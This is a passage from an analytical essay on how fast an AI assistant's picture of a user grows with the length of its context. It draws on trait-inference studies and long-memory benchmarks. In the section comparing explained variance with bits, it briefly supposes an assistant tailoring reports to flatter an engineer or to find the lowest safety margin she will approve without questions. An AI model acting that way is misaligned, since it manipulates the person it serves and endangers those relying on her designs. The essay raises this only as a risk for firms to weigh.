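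Screen recordings take up even more tokens. Epoch assumed 250 tokens per image and two images a second, so a million tokens would last about half an hour. The trillion-token window that Altman described as ideal would hold about 63 years of continuous recording, so his talk of putting a whole life into context sounds fairly literal. Text uses far fewer tokens. Epoch estimated that everything a worker reads and thinks in a day comes to about 100,000 tokens, so a million-token window would hold ten such days, and a year would need about 35 million tokens.

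### Counting the tokens about the person

A million tokens of chat with a companion and a million tokens of mesh data fill the same window, but they are very different amounts of evidence about a person. The bits-stored term in Chlon and Huang's law gives a way to see which tokens matter. Suppose the window contains the texts x₁, x₂, …, xₙ in order. The information they hold about the engineer's next decision Q adds up text by text:

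I(Q; x₁ … xₙ) = Σ I(Q; xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁).

Each term is the information about the user that one text adds to the texts before it. If xᵢ is one of the assistant's replies, the term is zero, because the assistant computed that reply from the earlier text, its fixed weights and some randomness in the choice of words, none of which adds anything new about her. All the information about her comes from her messages and from any file or record that depends on what she is like.

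The assistant's replies are still useful. If she writes "no, the other one", the assistant needs its previous reply to know what she rejected. A reply that restates her preference may also make it easier for the model to apply that preference later, which would reduce the decoding loss. But the replies add no bits of information about her, and neither does the output of a program that would have run the same way for any other engineer.

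The number of tokens about a user is a better measure of how much of her an episode contains than the episode's total length in tokens. If she writes h of the t tokens in an average exchange, a full window of W tokens contains W × h/t tokens of her writing. At twenty exchanges a day, the window fills in W/(20 × t) working days.

The next table applies this to three ways of using the assistant, with a window of a million tokens. The first row uses the median message lengths from ThoughtTrace. The other two use invented lengths of 100 tokens for each of her requests and 600 for each of the assistant's replies. In the agent row, each task also adds 50,000 tokens of files and program output.

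| How she uses the assistant | Tokens per exchange | Tokens she writes per exchange | Working days to fill the window | Her tokens in a full window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions | 574 | 13 | 87 | 22,600 |
| Detailed requests | 700 | 100 | 71 | 143,000 |
| Agent tasks | 50,700 | 100 | 1 | 2,000 |

A context window filled with detailed requests contains about seventy times as much of the user's writing as one filled with agent tasks. If a cap on total tokens stopped the chat assistant after a week, the same cap would stop the agent after two tasks, when it had seen only 200 tokens from the user.

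Over a year of 5,000 exchanges, the total is 2.9 million tokens for short questions, 3.5 million for detailed requests and about 254 million for agent tasks. She writes 65,000 of those tokens in the first case and 500,000 in each of the other two. In all three cases, a year of her own words would fit in one window. If a provider makes room by dropping old program output and old replies but keeping her messages, the window can fill and be cleared repeatedly while the assistant loses almost nothing she wrote.

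An agent may also learn about her from files it opens in the course of its work, such as one of her calculation sheets, which shows her usual safety margin, or a colleague's complaint about her late drawings. If she sends twenty emails a day of 150 tokens each, she writes 750,000 tokens of email in a working year. If the firm lets the agent search her mailbox and it loads all of those emails, it takes in more of her writing in one session than it would from a year of detailed requests. The length of twenty requests would then be a poor guide to what the episode contains, and the firm would have to count what the agent opens as well as what she types.

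## How fast knowledge of the user grows with episode length

Every message the engineer writes is evidence about her, but the hundredth adds much less than the first. How much less depends on what the assistant has to predict. A firm choosing an episode length needs at least a rough idea of how quickly the value of each new message falls.

### Why a cap on identifying bits does not work

The simplest limit would cap how many bits of information about the user an episode may contain. Singling out one person among the eight billion alive takes about 33 bits (log₂ of eight billion). On this reasoning, an assistant that holds fewer than 33 bits about the engineer cannot tell who she is.

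A few messages can use up that allowance. Suppose her firm employs 40 engineers. Picking out one of them takes log₂ 40, or 5.3 bits, so the firm's name on a drawing has already supplied the other 27.6 bits needed to identify her. Her project and office would usually supply the last 5.3. An assistant that stayed under the cap would have to stop before it had finished reading what she wanted done.

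Identifying the user is also of little use by itself. Unless she is well known enough for the model's weights to contain information about her, knowing who she is doesn't help the assistant predict her reaction to a welded joint any better than a colleague's. Resetting the context can't keep her anonymous through an ordinary working morning, but it can limit the more detailed picture that builds up afterwards, such as how much risk she tolerates and which parts of a report she skips.

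### The growth curve for one trait

Consider one stable trait, the safety margin the engineer likes to see in a design. Let T be the distance between her preferred margin and the average engineer's, and let V be the variance of T across engineers. No single exchange reveals T exactly. Each one gives a noisy reading,

xᵢ = T + eᵢ,

where eᵢ is everything else that affected exchange i, such as a tight budget or an anxious client. Assume that the trait and the noise both follow normal distributions, and that the noise has variance N and is independent from one exchange to the next. The whole curve then depends on one number,

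k = N / V.

Before the first exchange, the assistant's best guess is the average engineer, and its expected squared error is V. Bayes' rule for normal distributions adds up precisions, which are reciprocals of variances. Each reading has precision 1/N, so after n exchanges

1 / (variance left) = 1/V + n/N,

which rearranges to

variance left = V × k / (n + k).

The share of the variance that the assistant has explained is therefore

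R(n) = n / (n + k).

The information it has gained about T is half the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the variance has shrunk:

I(n) = ½ log₂(1 + n/k) bits.

The assistant needs k exchanges to explain half the variance. The table uses k = 20 as an illustration, not a measured value. It gives the assistant's typical error as a fraction of the standard deviation among engineers, and converts exchanges into the engineer's working days at twenty exchanges a day.

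| Exchanges | Working days | Share of variance explained | Typical error | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | ¼ | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 1.73 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 3.33 |
| 5,000 | 250 | 0.996 | 0.06 | 3.99 |

The first exchange explains 4.8% of the variance, and the 201st adds 0.04%. The saturation length is the episode length beyond which more history adds little to the model's knowledge of the user. The curve has no corner to mark that point, so someone has to choose a level. Reaching a share s takes

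n = k × s / (1 − s)

exchanges, which is 9k for 90% and 99k for 99%. With k = 20, the assistant reaches 90% after 180 exchanges, or nine working days.

Suppose a colleague of the engineer sends 2,000 requests a year, and the firm resets his assistant after every 200. By the end of each episode the assistant has explained 0.91 of the variance in the trait, compared with 0.99 after a full year without resets. It therefore still reaches about 92% of the explained variance it would have reached without them. Resets look much more effective at limiting what the assistant learns when the learning is measured in bits, since it gains 1.73 bits instead of 3.33.

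### Explained variance or bits

Suppose engineers at a firm prefer a safety factor of 2.0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. After 200 exchanges the assistant can estimate one engineer's preference to within about 0.15, and after 2,000 to within about 0.05. Both figures describe the same assistant, and which one to use depends on what the firm is worried about.

An error of 0.15 is small enough for an assistant to write a report that will please a cautious reader. For a firm worried about flattery, or about arguments that play to someone's general temperament, explained variance is the relevant measure, and it shows that resetting every 200 exchanges does very little to stop the assistant from learning this trait. Finding the lowest margin that the same reader will approve without asking questions takes more precision. For a firm worried about that, the error and the number of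 bits are better measures, and the reset leaves the assistant three times less precise than it would be without one.

Measuring knowledge in bits can also overstate the benefit of a reset. Each halving of the error counts as one more bit, whether or not any decision depends on it. If nobody can exploit the difference between an error of 0.15 and one of 0.05, keeping the extra 1.6 bits from the assistant protects nobody.

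### Estimating k from a measurement

One test result is enough for a first estimate of k, because the formula for the share can be turned round:

k = n × (1 − R) / R.

If an assistant explains 30% of the variance in a trait after 10 exchanges, k is 10 × 0.7 / 0.3, or about 23, and the curve predicts 90% at 200 exchanges. If the measured share were 25% instead, k would be 30 and the prediction 87%. At 35%, k would be 19 and the prediction 91%. So if the curve has the right shape, a rough measurement on short episodes gives a fairly good estimate of the share for long ones.

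A correlation has to be squared before it goes into the formula, so a correlation of 0.55 is a share of 0.30. The test should also average over many of the person's reactions, because noise dominates any single one. With k = 20, even an assistant that knew T exactly would explain less than 5% of the variance in one reaction.

The third mistake is to assume that the curve always climbs to 1. Some errors are the same in every exchange. The engineer may be more cautious in writing than in her decisions, or the model may misread dry humour as irritation. Averaging over more exchanges does not remove such an error, and it puts a ceiling c on the share. The curve becomes

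1/R(n) = 1/c + k/n.

Telling a low ceiling from slow learning takes measurements at two different episode lengths. A plot of 1/R against 1/n is a straight line that meets the vertical axis at 1/c, so two points are enough to find the ceiling c.

### Many traits, and a person who changes

A person has more than one trait. If the traits are independent, the bits add up:

I(n) = Σ ½ log₂(1 + n/kⱼ),

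where kⱼ belongs to trait j. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2001), in *Predictability, Complexity, and Learning*, studied the general problem of how much the past of a process reveals about its future. When d unknown numbers govern the process, the information grows like (d/2) log₂ n. When no finite set of numbers describes it, the information can grow faster, as a power of n. Their result covers the first term of Chlon and Huang's law, the bits stored, when the thing to predict is everything the user will do next.

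The sum depends heavily on how often each trait shows. If every exchange bears on all of fifty traits with k = 20, the assistant gains 86 bits in 200 exchanges and 166 in 2,000. If each exchange bears on only one of the fifty, each trait gets a fiftieth of the readings, so k is in effect 1,000. The assistant then explains 17% of the variance in each trait after 200 exchanges and 67% after 2,000, so a reset every 200 exchanges holds it to a quarter of what it would explain after 2,000. The engineer's writing style shows in everything she sends, but her view of one particular supplier may come up once a month, so the same reset limits what the assistant learns about that view much more than what it learns about her style.

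People also change. Suppose the engineer's preferred margin takes a small random step after each exchange, with a size s of 0.01 standard deviations. Over her year of 5,000 exchanges that adds up to a drift of about 0.7 standard deviations. The assistant keeps learning while its older evidence goes out of date, and its error settles where the two effects balance. For small steps, this leaves it as uncertain as it would be about an unchanging person after

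n = √k / s − k

exchanges. With k = 20 that is about 430. However long the episode runs, the assistant never knows her current margin better than that, so an episode of several thousand exchanges is little worse for her than one of a thousand. A long record could still show how she changes, for example that she grows more cautious after every failed inspection, which a short episode may never reveal.

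### Two hours of interview

Few studies vary how much material about a person a model receives. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) comes close to a direct test. An AI voice interviewer talked to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, which covers attitudes and circumstances, took a personality test, and played economic games for real money. The researchers put each transcript in a model's context window and asked the model to answer as that person would. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, and a typical call takes about 21,000 tokens of input, or 2% of a million-token window.

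| What the prediction used | Survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| A random fifth of the interview | 67.1% |
| The whole interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the person's other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Knowledge of the individual can add at most about 20 points here, the gap between predicting the most common answer and matching the person's own consistency. The full interview closed half of that gap. A fifth of the interview, around 24 minutes of talk, kept 74% of the full interview's lead over demographics.

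Those two leads, 6.7 and 9.0 points, give a rough fit for the curve with a ceiling. The halfway point comes at about a tenth of an interview, or some 600 words. The ceiling is just above 70%, so a second and third interview of the same kind would add less than a point. The fit only illustrates the shape, because a curve with two free parameters can always fit two points, and matched answers are not quite the same as explained variance. The 600 words also come from an interview designed to make people talk about themselves, and an engineer asking about pumps would reveal much less per word.

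Survey answers added another 3.4 points after the gains from the interview had nearly levelled off. Knowledge of the user can therefore start growing again when a new kind of evidence becomes available, as it might if the firm let the engineering assistant read her email.

Park and colleagues also tested how much the wording mattered by replacing each transcript with a bullet-point summary. With the summaries, the model matched 68.7% of answers and kept 91% of the interview's lead over demographics. Most of what the model learned came from the content of people's answers rather than their wording, so summarizing a history does not by itself remove much knowledge of the person.

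The ceiling depends partly on the model. Given the interviews and survey answers, the open-weights model Qwen3.5-27B matched 69.0% of the answers. Fine-tuning on other participants taught it to get more out of each individual's history, and it then matched 75.2% from the same material. When it was fine-tuned and tested with demographic details alone, it reached only 62.2%.

Predictions of personality show why one measurement can mislead. With the interview, the correlation between predicted and actual scores on the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) was 0.83 when comparing the pattern of the five scores within each person. Demographics alone reached 0.73 on this measure. For predicting who is more extraverted than whom, the interview gave a correlation of 0.56, which accounts for 31% of the variance.

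If the curve rose to a ceiling of 1, reaching 31% after one interview would make k about 2.2 interviews, and a fifth of an interview would keep only 27% of the full interview's gain. On the within-person measure, the shortened interview kept about 70% of the full interview's lead over demographics. The two measures differ, so the comparison is loose, but it fits quick learning up to a low ceiling much better than a slow climb. If so, more talk of the same sort would add little to the model's picture of someone's personality.

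On the economic games, the interviews and survey answers did not improve accuracy. No participant said in their transcript how they would play, and the model found a basis for inferring it in only 5.5% of cases. For some behaviour, knowledge of the user does not grow with episode length because the conversation never covers it.

### Five hundred survey answers

The *Twin-2K-500* dataset (2025), by Toubia, Gui and colleagues, contains more than 500 answers from each of over 2,000 Americans. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), the questions included 279 from personality tests and 85 on cognitive ability. Models given some of a person's answers predicted that person's other answers with 87% of the accuracy the person achieved when answering again.

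Much of that high figure comes from knowing people in general rather than the individual. The same calculation on Park and colleagues' figures gives 75% for guessing the sample's most common answer and 87% for using the whole interview.

Peng and colleagues ran a harder test in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) and got worse results. They put each person's complete *Twin-2K-500* data in the context window and predicted their responses in 19 new studies. The full data did not significantly improve accuracy over 14 demographic details, though it modestly raised the correlation with people's real responses. Park and colleagues ran several of the same checks on their own simulations and got better results. With interviews and surveys together, the model's answers matched the person's 73% of the time and matched a prediction from demographics 69% of the time.

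The two studies used different models and asked different questions, so neither result refutes the other. Park and colleagues suggest that survey answers predict attitudes well because surveys are designed to measure attitudes. Five hundred answers may contain a lot of evidence about one trait and almost none about another, so n in the curve should count only the exchanges that bear on the trait in question.

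### Personality from ordinary chats

Chats are less informative than interviews, and the gap depends on who steers the chat. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024), people talked to versions of ChatGPT with different instructions. When the chatbot was told to assess the user's personality, the scores it inferred had an average correlation of 0.44 with the user's own scores. In conversations closer to everyday use, the average was 0.13.

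Squaring those correlations gives 19% and 1.6% of the variance. On the simple curve, k would be about 4 conversations for the chatbot that probes and about 62 for the one that doesn't. The share depends only on n/k, so making k fifteen times larger reduces it as much as making the episode fifteen times shorter. A firm may limit what its assistant learns more by telling it not to ask personal questions than by shortening the episode, though the instruction doesn't affect what the engineer volunteers.

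In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), scores from a chat correlated with a standard questionnaire at 0.38 to 0.58, the same range as in earlier studies. Extraversion was the easiest trait to estimate and agreeableness the hardest. In *Investigating Large Language Models in Inferring Personality Traits from User Conversations* (2025), estimates from two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, were only weakly related to the reference scores, and both models underestimated extraversion and neuroticism. Longer conversations would not correct this consistent error.

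### What RealCompanion's reconstructions show

RealCompanion, unlike the other sources, contains months of conversation with the same people. Behnam and colleagues gave each person's full history to three agent systems, built on Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and had them write a persona covering personality, demographics, quirks and habits of thought. The systems recovered 86–89% of what the reference personas contained, but only 56–59% of what they wrote was in the reference.

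For each system, all three runs agreed with the reference on 62–70% of the Big Five levels. Every miss was one level off on a three-level scale. Agreement showed no significant trend with history length, although the ten histories vary greatly in length.

This evidence is too weak to prove that a model's knowledge of personality saturates almost at once. With ten people, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the analysis could easily miss a moderate trend. The ten people also never took a personality test. Models wrote the reference personas from the same chats, and the researchers then reviewed them by hand. The scores therefore measure how far two sets of models agree in their reading of a conversation, and even perfect agreement could reflect a shared mistake about the person.

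A flat result also fits the curve with k = 20. If the user wrote half of the 115 messages in the shortest history, the assistant would already have explained about three quarters of the variance.

The low precision is also partly an artifact of the pipeline that produced the reference personas. Its later stages read only a limited number of characters, so on long histories they dropped traits for which earlier stages had found evidence. On the four longest histories, earlier stages had supported 83–94% of the personality dimensions that the systems listed but the reference personas lacked. The score counts these as errors, but many may be true.

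### Reading too much into a few messages

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) provides better evidence that models infer too much about people, because humans did the judging. Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model, listed the attributes that users expressed or implied in their conversations, and three annotators judged whether each attribute was acceptable. They found an additional 22% of the attributes problematic when the conversations were real rather than invented by models.

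GPT-5.4 classified the reasons why 1,225 attributes were uncertain. The most common reason, at 53.9%, was overgeneralisation, such as concluding from one translation request that someone is learning French. The annotators often disagreed, so the percentages are approximate.

The best estimate of T after n exchanges is the average reading multiplied by n/(n + k), which keeps the guess close to the average person until the evidence builds up. With k = 20, the assistant should move only 1/21 of the way from the average person toward the reading after one exchange. If it takes the readings at face value instead, its squared error is V × k/n.

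| Exchanges | Squared error, cautious estimate | Squared error, readings at face value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 V | 4.00 V |
| 20 | 0.50 V | 1.00 V |
| 200 | 0.09 V | 0.10 V |

After 5 exchanges, the overconfident assistant does four times worse than one that assumes the engineer is average. The two do equally well at 20 exchanges, and by 200 the overconfidence hardly matters. A model that infers too much about its users is therefore most dangerous in short episodes.

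A developer shouldn't rely on this, because the fault is easy to repair. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier to flag unsupported attributes and sent the flagged ones back to the model for revision. In a trial on 250 attributes, people accepted 58% before revision and more than 90% after.

### Different kinds of knowledge

The assistant can learn some facts from a single sentence. If the engineer writes that she never wants welded joints, that is a very precise measurement of her preference. If its noise variance is a tenth of the trait variance, the sentence is as informative as 200 ordinary exchanges with k = 20. Likewise, once she has mentioned her age, employer or home town, the assistant has nothing more to learn about it.

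A user may never mention their demographic details. In RealCompanion's reference personas, 147 of the 160 slots for these details are empty, and Behnam and colleagues remark that people almost never state their census category to a companion. Leaving these details out protects a user only partly. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero, Balunović and colleagues (2023) showed that language models could infer location, income and sex from people's Reddit posts.

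The interview study gives some idea of what people reveal without being asked the exact question. Participants stated or implied their answers to about 70% of the survey's questions on facts and behaviour, but to only about a quarter of those on political, social and moral attitudes. The interviews covered 84% of the personality items on neuroticism and 29% of those on openness. Worried people tend to talk about their worries, and the model needs very little of this talk to detect that they are worried.

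The number of facts about events in a user's life grows roughly in proportion to the length of the history, without levelling off, because new deadlines, quarrels and illnesses keep happening. RealCompanion's profiles contain 5 to 26 facts for each of the five lightest users and 227 to 797 for each of the four heaviest. The pipeline that built the profiles read long histories in pieces and merged the results, which may have inflated the larger counts.

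By contrast, a message or two can reveal the engineer's mood, such as being tired or angry, but that knowledge is nearly useless by the next day. Resetting the context often enough to hide mood from the assistant would leave no room for a useful conversation.

The table compares these kinds of knowledge for the colleague with 2,000 exchanges a year and a reset every 200. The third column shows what the assistant knows at the end of an episode, relative to what it would know after a year without resets. The exact percentages in two of the rows come from the growth curve, and the other rows are rough judgements.

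| Kind of knowledge | How it grows | What the reset leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics and stated preferences | In steps, when he mentions them | Whatever he has mentioned in that episode |
| Current mood | Within a message or two, then expires | All of it |
| Personality | Quickly, up to a ceiling | Most of it |
| A preference that shows in every exchange (k = 20) | Fast, then flat | 92% of the explained variance, 52% of the bits |
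| A habit that shows in one exchange in fifty (k = 1,000) | Slowly | 25% of the explained variance, 17% of the bits |
| Events in his life | In proportion to the history | About 10% |

All these figures assume that the model makes full use of every exchange in its window. In the formula, more evidence never hurts, but it can make a real model's answers worse. *PersonaFactor* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-8B, on questions with varying amounts of a user's history. The model's scores improved rapidly over the first few items and then levelled off, as the curve predicts. With more history, they sometimes dipped slightly, which the paper attributes to irrelevant or competing preferences diluting the useful ones.

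## How much of a long history the model uses

Real models use long inputs less well than short ones, which adds to the decoding loss in Chlon and Huang's law. If that loss were large enough, it would by itself limit what the model learns about the user, and a firm could let episodes run longer than the growth curve suggests. How much protection it gives depends on what the model has to extract from the history.

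### A single remark and a general impression

Suppose the engineer mentions in March that one supplier's bolts sheared on a coastal site, and in November she asks for a bracket near the sea. To use the remark, the assistant has to find one sentence among thousands of exchanges. Evidence of her preferred safety margin, by contrast, is spread over hundreds of requests, so the model can overlook half of them and still reach almost the same estimate. The best estimate of such a trait is close to the average of the estimates from individual requests. Attention computes a weighted average, so spreading it over many relevant exchanges does little harm.

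The growth curve gives a rough measure of the difference. Take the colleague who sends 2,000 requests a year, put the whole year in the window, and suppose the model uses only a random share f of the exchanges. It then has f × n readings of a trait instead of n, and the share of variance it explains is

R = f × n / (f × n + k).

For a remark he made only once, the chance that the model uses it is simply f.

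| Share of exchanges used | Chance of using a single remark | Variance explained, trait in every exchange (k = 20) | Variance explained, habit in one exchange in fifty (k = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| 25% | 25% | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.91 | 0.17 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.50 | 0.02 |

A model that uses a tenth of his year misses nine out of ten single remarks, but it explains 91% of the variance in a trait that shows in everything he sends. The calculation is crude because a real model doesn't pick exchanges at random, and it would do worse if it relied mostly on recent or striking ones. But the result is consistent with the interview study by Park and colleagues, in which a fifth of the transcript gave about three quarters of the benefit of the full transcript. A model that uses only a small part of a long history should therefore miss rare habits and isolated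 remarks much more often than it misses general character.

### Why performance falls with length

Part of the cause is training, because developers usually train a model on fairly short texts and extend its window near the end. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) trained 26 models of about seven billion weights on the same data, first in texts of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens and then in texts of 64,000. The models differed only in a few design choices, all found in well-known model families, including the shorter training length and letting several attention operations share keys and values, which shrinks the cache. Each choice did little harm alone, but three or more together cut scores on a long-text benchmark by up to 47%. Tests on short texts barely predicted which models would do badly on long ones. Even after 50 billion tokens of training on long texts,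 the worst design was still behind the best-known one after one billion.

Training at full length may also do little to improve a model's scores on ordinary tests. According to *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), the benefit of a longer training window tends to level off or reverse once the window is ten to a hundred times as long as the typical test text, though the evidence for this is only suggestive. If the pattern holds, a provider whose customers mostly send short chats has a reason to undertrain the model on the far end of its window.

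Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026), in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, isolated another cause in the architecture. Each layer runs several attention operations, or heads, side by side. For the same number of weights and the same size of cache, a designer can use many heads with short query and key vectors or a few heads with long ones. Tokui and colleagues trained models of three billion weights both ways, first on texts of 4,096 tokens and then on texts of 262,144. On retrieval tasks between 4,000 and 256,000 tokens long, the model with 32 heads and vectors of 128 numbers averaged 35.9 out of 100, while the model with 8 heads and vectors of 512 numbers averaged 50.9. After further training on instructions, the scores were 48.3 and 58.5, while the average on eight short-text tests differed little between the two designs (49.7 and 50.5).

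Even with wider heads, every version still did worse at the longest lengths, and the largest models in the experiment were far smaller than a commercial assistant. But the short-text scores are worrying for a firm that relies on its assistant's poor memory, because a new model could cost the same to run and perform the same on the usual benchmarks, yet read a year of the engineer's messages much better.

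A further cause is that all the tokens in the window share a fixed amount of attention. Suppose the sentence that holds the answer has a matching score of 100, in invented units, and each irrelevant token scores 0.01. A thousand irrelevant tokens add 10 to the total, so the sentence gets 91% of the attention. If the window also contains three similar sentences that score 80 each, its share drops to 29%. With a million irrelevant tokens and no similar sentences, its share would be 1%. Nikolay Savinov of Google DeepMind gave this kind of explanation in 2025 and advised people to trim irrelevant material, according to The Decoder's *Yet another study finds that overloading LLMs with information leads to worse results*.

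*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) tested how different kinds of surrounding text affect recall. Five small models, the largest with three billion weights, had to recall a made-up fact, such as the secret code of the river, from a longer text. When the rest of the text was random words, random numbers or a repeated sentence, four of the five models got 97–100% right at up to 4,000 tokens, and one of the four still did so at 32,000. When Liu instead used sentences of the same form about other codes, some of which gave the river a different code, that model's accuracy fell to 11–21% at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. The contradictory sentences caused nearly all of this drop. The share of attention on the correct sentence explained 35–58% of the variation in errors, and text length explained 2–8%.

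Liu's test is harsh because the contradictory sentences differed from the right one only in the number, so a model had little to tell them apart by. The engineer's history has dates and an order, but it also contains many similar statements, since one person's requests over a year are mostly alike. If she asked for a factor of 2.0 on one bridge, 2.5 on another and then revised the first, the assistant has to pick the current figure out from all three statements.

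Irrelevant text can lower a model's accuracy. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), an earlier test of 18 models including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, varied only the amount of text around the sentence containing the answer. Performance fell as the text grew, and fell faster when the question and answer shared fewer words. Adding one misleading sentence, such as advice the writer no longer believed, lowered accuracy, and adding four lowered it further. Chroma used real essays and research papers as filler, which resemble the answer more than random numbers do, and this may explain much of the disagreement with Liu. Liu also found that padding a multiple-choice test with 4,000 tokens of blank space cut one model's score from 59% to 36%, so length alone can damage some kinds of reasoning.

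### What companion users refer back to

Replies in RealCompanion's histories rarely need one of these distant remarks. In Behnam and colleagues' random sample, 3.4% of messages depended on something outside the current thread, or 1.3% on a stricter count that leaves out cases where the subject was still on the screen. When a message did depend on something older, the nearest message it needed was typically 450 messages back and the furthest 2,157. For the heaviest user, 2,157 messages are about three weeks of conversation and 175,000 tokens.

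Few messages need something from outside the thread, so a weak method can look good on average. Behnam and colleagues checked how often the five most recent messages included one that the reply needed. The rate was 95.9% across all test messages that needed something earlier, but 2.2% for those that needed something from outside the thread. A keyword search found a needed message in 24.8% of these distant cases. These figures measure how well methods select messages, not how well a model reads a history already in its window, but they show why an average over ordinary chat is a poor measure of distant recall.

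Older messages did help when a reply needed them. Behnam and colleagues had a model answer with different messages in its context and scored each reply from 0 to 2 against a reference. On the 167 messages where the reference reply used older material, supplying the right messages instead of the last three raised the score by an average of 0.455. A model that saw a message and the three before it was barely better than chance at telling whether the reply needed anything older. Yet when the researchers labelled ten earlier messages as "retrieved memories", models referred to the past 10 to 14 percentage points more often, even when there was no need to.

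The assistant might therefore answer the November request without connecting it to the bolts that sheared in March. That would be a poor answer, but weak evidence that the assistant knows little about her. Behnam and colleagues' agent systems recovered most of each person's persona from the same histories in which single remarks were hard to locate.

### Benchmarks of long user histories

Most tests of memory in long conversations use questions about model-written histories. LongMemEval is among the most widely used. Its standard version has 500 questions, each with its own history. *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (2026) lists the five abilities they test: extracting facts, combining information from several sessions, following updates, reasoning about time, and declining to answer when the history doesn't contain the answer.

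Good search can make up for much of a model's weakness on these questions. *MemStrata* (2026) reports 95% accuracy on LongMemEval with a system that selects about 24,000 tokens of the history and passes them to Qwen 3.8 27B, an open model small enough to run locally. That is about 22% of a history in the standard version. A longer version has the same questions but histories of roughly 1.5 million tokens, more than the million-token windows now on sale can hold, and the selection is only 1.6% of each history. On a sample of questions from the longer version, the system did slightly better than a plain similarity search, but the difference could easily be chance.

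Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues (2025) built the BEAM benchmark in *Beyond a Million Tokens*, with 2,000 questions and 100 invented conversations of 100,000 to 10 million tokens. Three of the models they tested had million-token windows: Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 nano. The table shows the average of these three models' published scores, from 0 to 1, with the whole conversation in context.

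| Ability | 100,000 tokens | 500,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the user's preferences | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Extracting facts | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Using updated facts | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Combining facts from different places | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| All ten abilities | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

The models became much worse at tracking updates and joining scattered facts, but followed preferences about as well at a million tokens as at 100,000. This is roughly what the distinction between a remark and an impression predicts. The evidence is thin, because the questions at each length come from different conversations and the scores are low throughout. The models are also from 2025, and two of them are cheap. Replacing the whole conversation with the five most relevant exchanges raised the average at a million tokens from 0.22 to 0.29, so some of the information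 the models failed to use was easy to retrieve.

Preferences that change are harder to track. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) contains six months of generated conversation for each of 360 simulated users, averaging about 163,000 tokens per user. In one example, a woman who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and then prefers direct frameworks. She mentions the new job but not the new preference. The model then chooses among five replies, one of which suits her old preference. Older benchmarks such as PersonaMem and its successor also test preferences over more than 100,000 tokens, but they don't deliberately include the outdated preference among the possible answers. A wrong answer could therefore mean either that the model forgot what the user said or that it failed to update the preference.

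The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose the correct answer 52.8% of the time, and ten models did worse than the 20% expected from guessing. Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models answered wrongly without the history, which makes the set unusually hard. When they relaxed this filter, average accuracy rose by about 12 points. All 25 models did worse on preferences that had changed than on stable ones.

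Li and colleagues then gave 200 of the questions about changed preferences to two much newer models. With the full history, Gemini 4 Argon got 63.5% right and GPT-6 Astra 28.5%. With only the relevant conversations, typically about 5,300 tokens, they scored 58.0% and 27.0%. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised those scores by 11 and 22 points. Removing more than 95% of the text did not improve the scores, so the length of the history was not what held these models back. They failed to infer the change from the evidence, although a majority of three human annotators inferred it in 87% of the cases they checked.

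These histories fill about a sixth of a million-token window, so the result doesn't show how the two models would do with a full one. Search doesn't always improve accuracy. For Claude Opus 4.5, replacing the history with the ten turns that best matched the question's keywords lowered accuracy on changed preferences from 52.1% to 42.2%. A conversation about a new job may share no words with a later question about how to give advice, so a keyword search can miss it.

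### Whether a weak memory protects the user

There is a reasonable case that long episodes are safer than the size of the window suggests. Several of these tests found worse results at lengths far below a million tokens, and a year of one person's requests contains a lot of the competing material that hurts results most. In *You don't need long context* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol did at least as well on long agent tasks with its window capped as without the cap, at every size tried. So did Claude Opus 4.5, except at the tightest cap of 16,000 tokens, where it lost 1.2 points. Perhaps the agents weren't using much of the window even without the cap.

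That inference goes too far, because the capped agents still had summaries of the older material and a task may not need its early steps. If a coding agent finishes its job without an old error message, that doesn't show whether it could describe its user.

The tests also measure failures that matter little for the danger in question. An assistant that can't say which supplier the engineer complained about in March may still know that she reads summaries closely and skips load tables. Even an outdated picture of a user is often a good one. Li and colleagues tracked 160 people through planned life events, and only 17.5% of the events shifted several related preferences by a large amount.

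The shortfall may not shrink with each new model. GPT-6 Astra answered fewer than half as many HorizonBench questions as Gemini 4 Argon, so new models don't all improve equally. Developers can reduce the shortfall by changing the design of the attention heads, training for longer on long texts, or adding a search tool. A firm could also reduce it without a new model by choosing a higher reasoning setting. In Dou and colleagues' *CL-bench*, every model did worse as the context grew, and a higher reasoning setting helped more models at long lengths than at short ones.

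An agent can also read a history more than once. The systems that rebuilt RealCompanion's personas processed between 18 million and 546 million tokens, for histories that total about two million. The system that processed the least did about as well as the one that processed the most.

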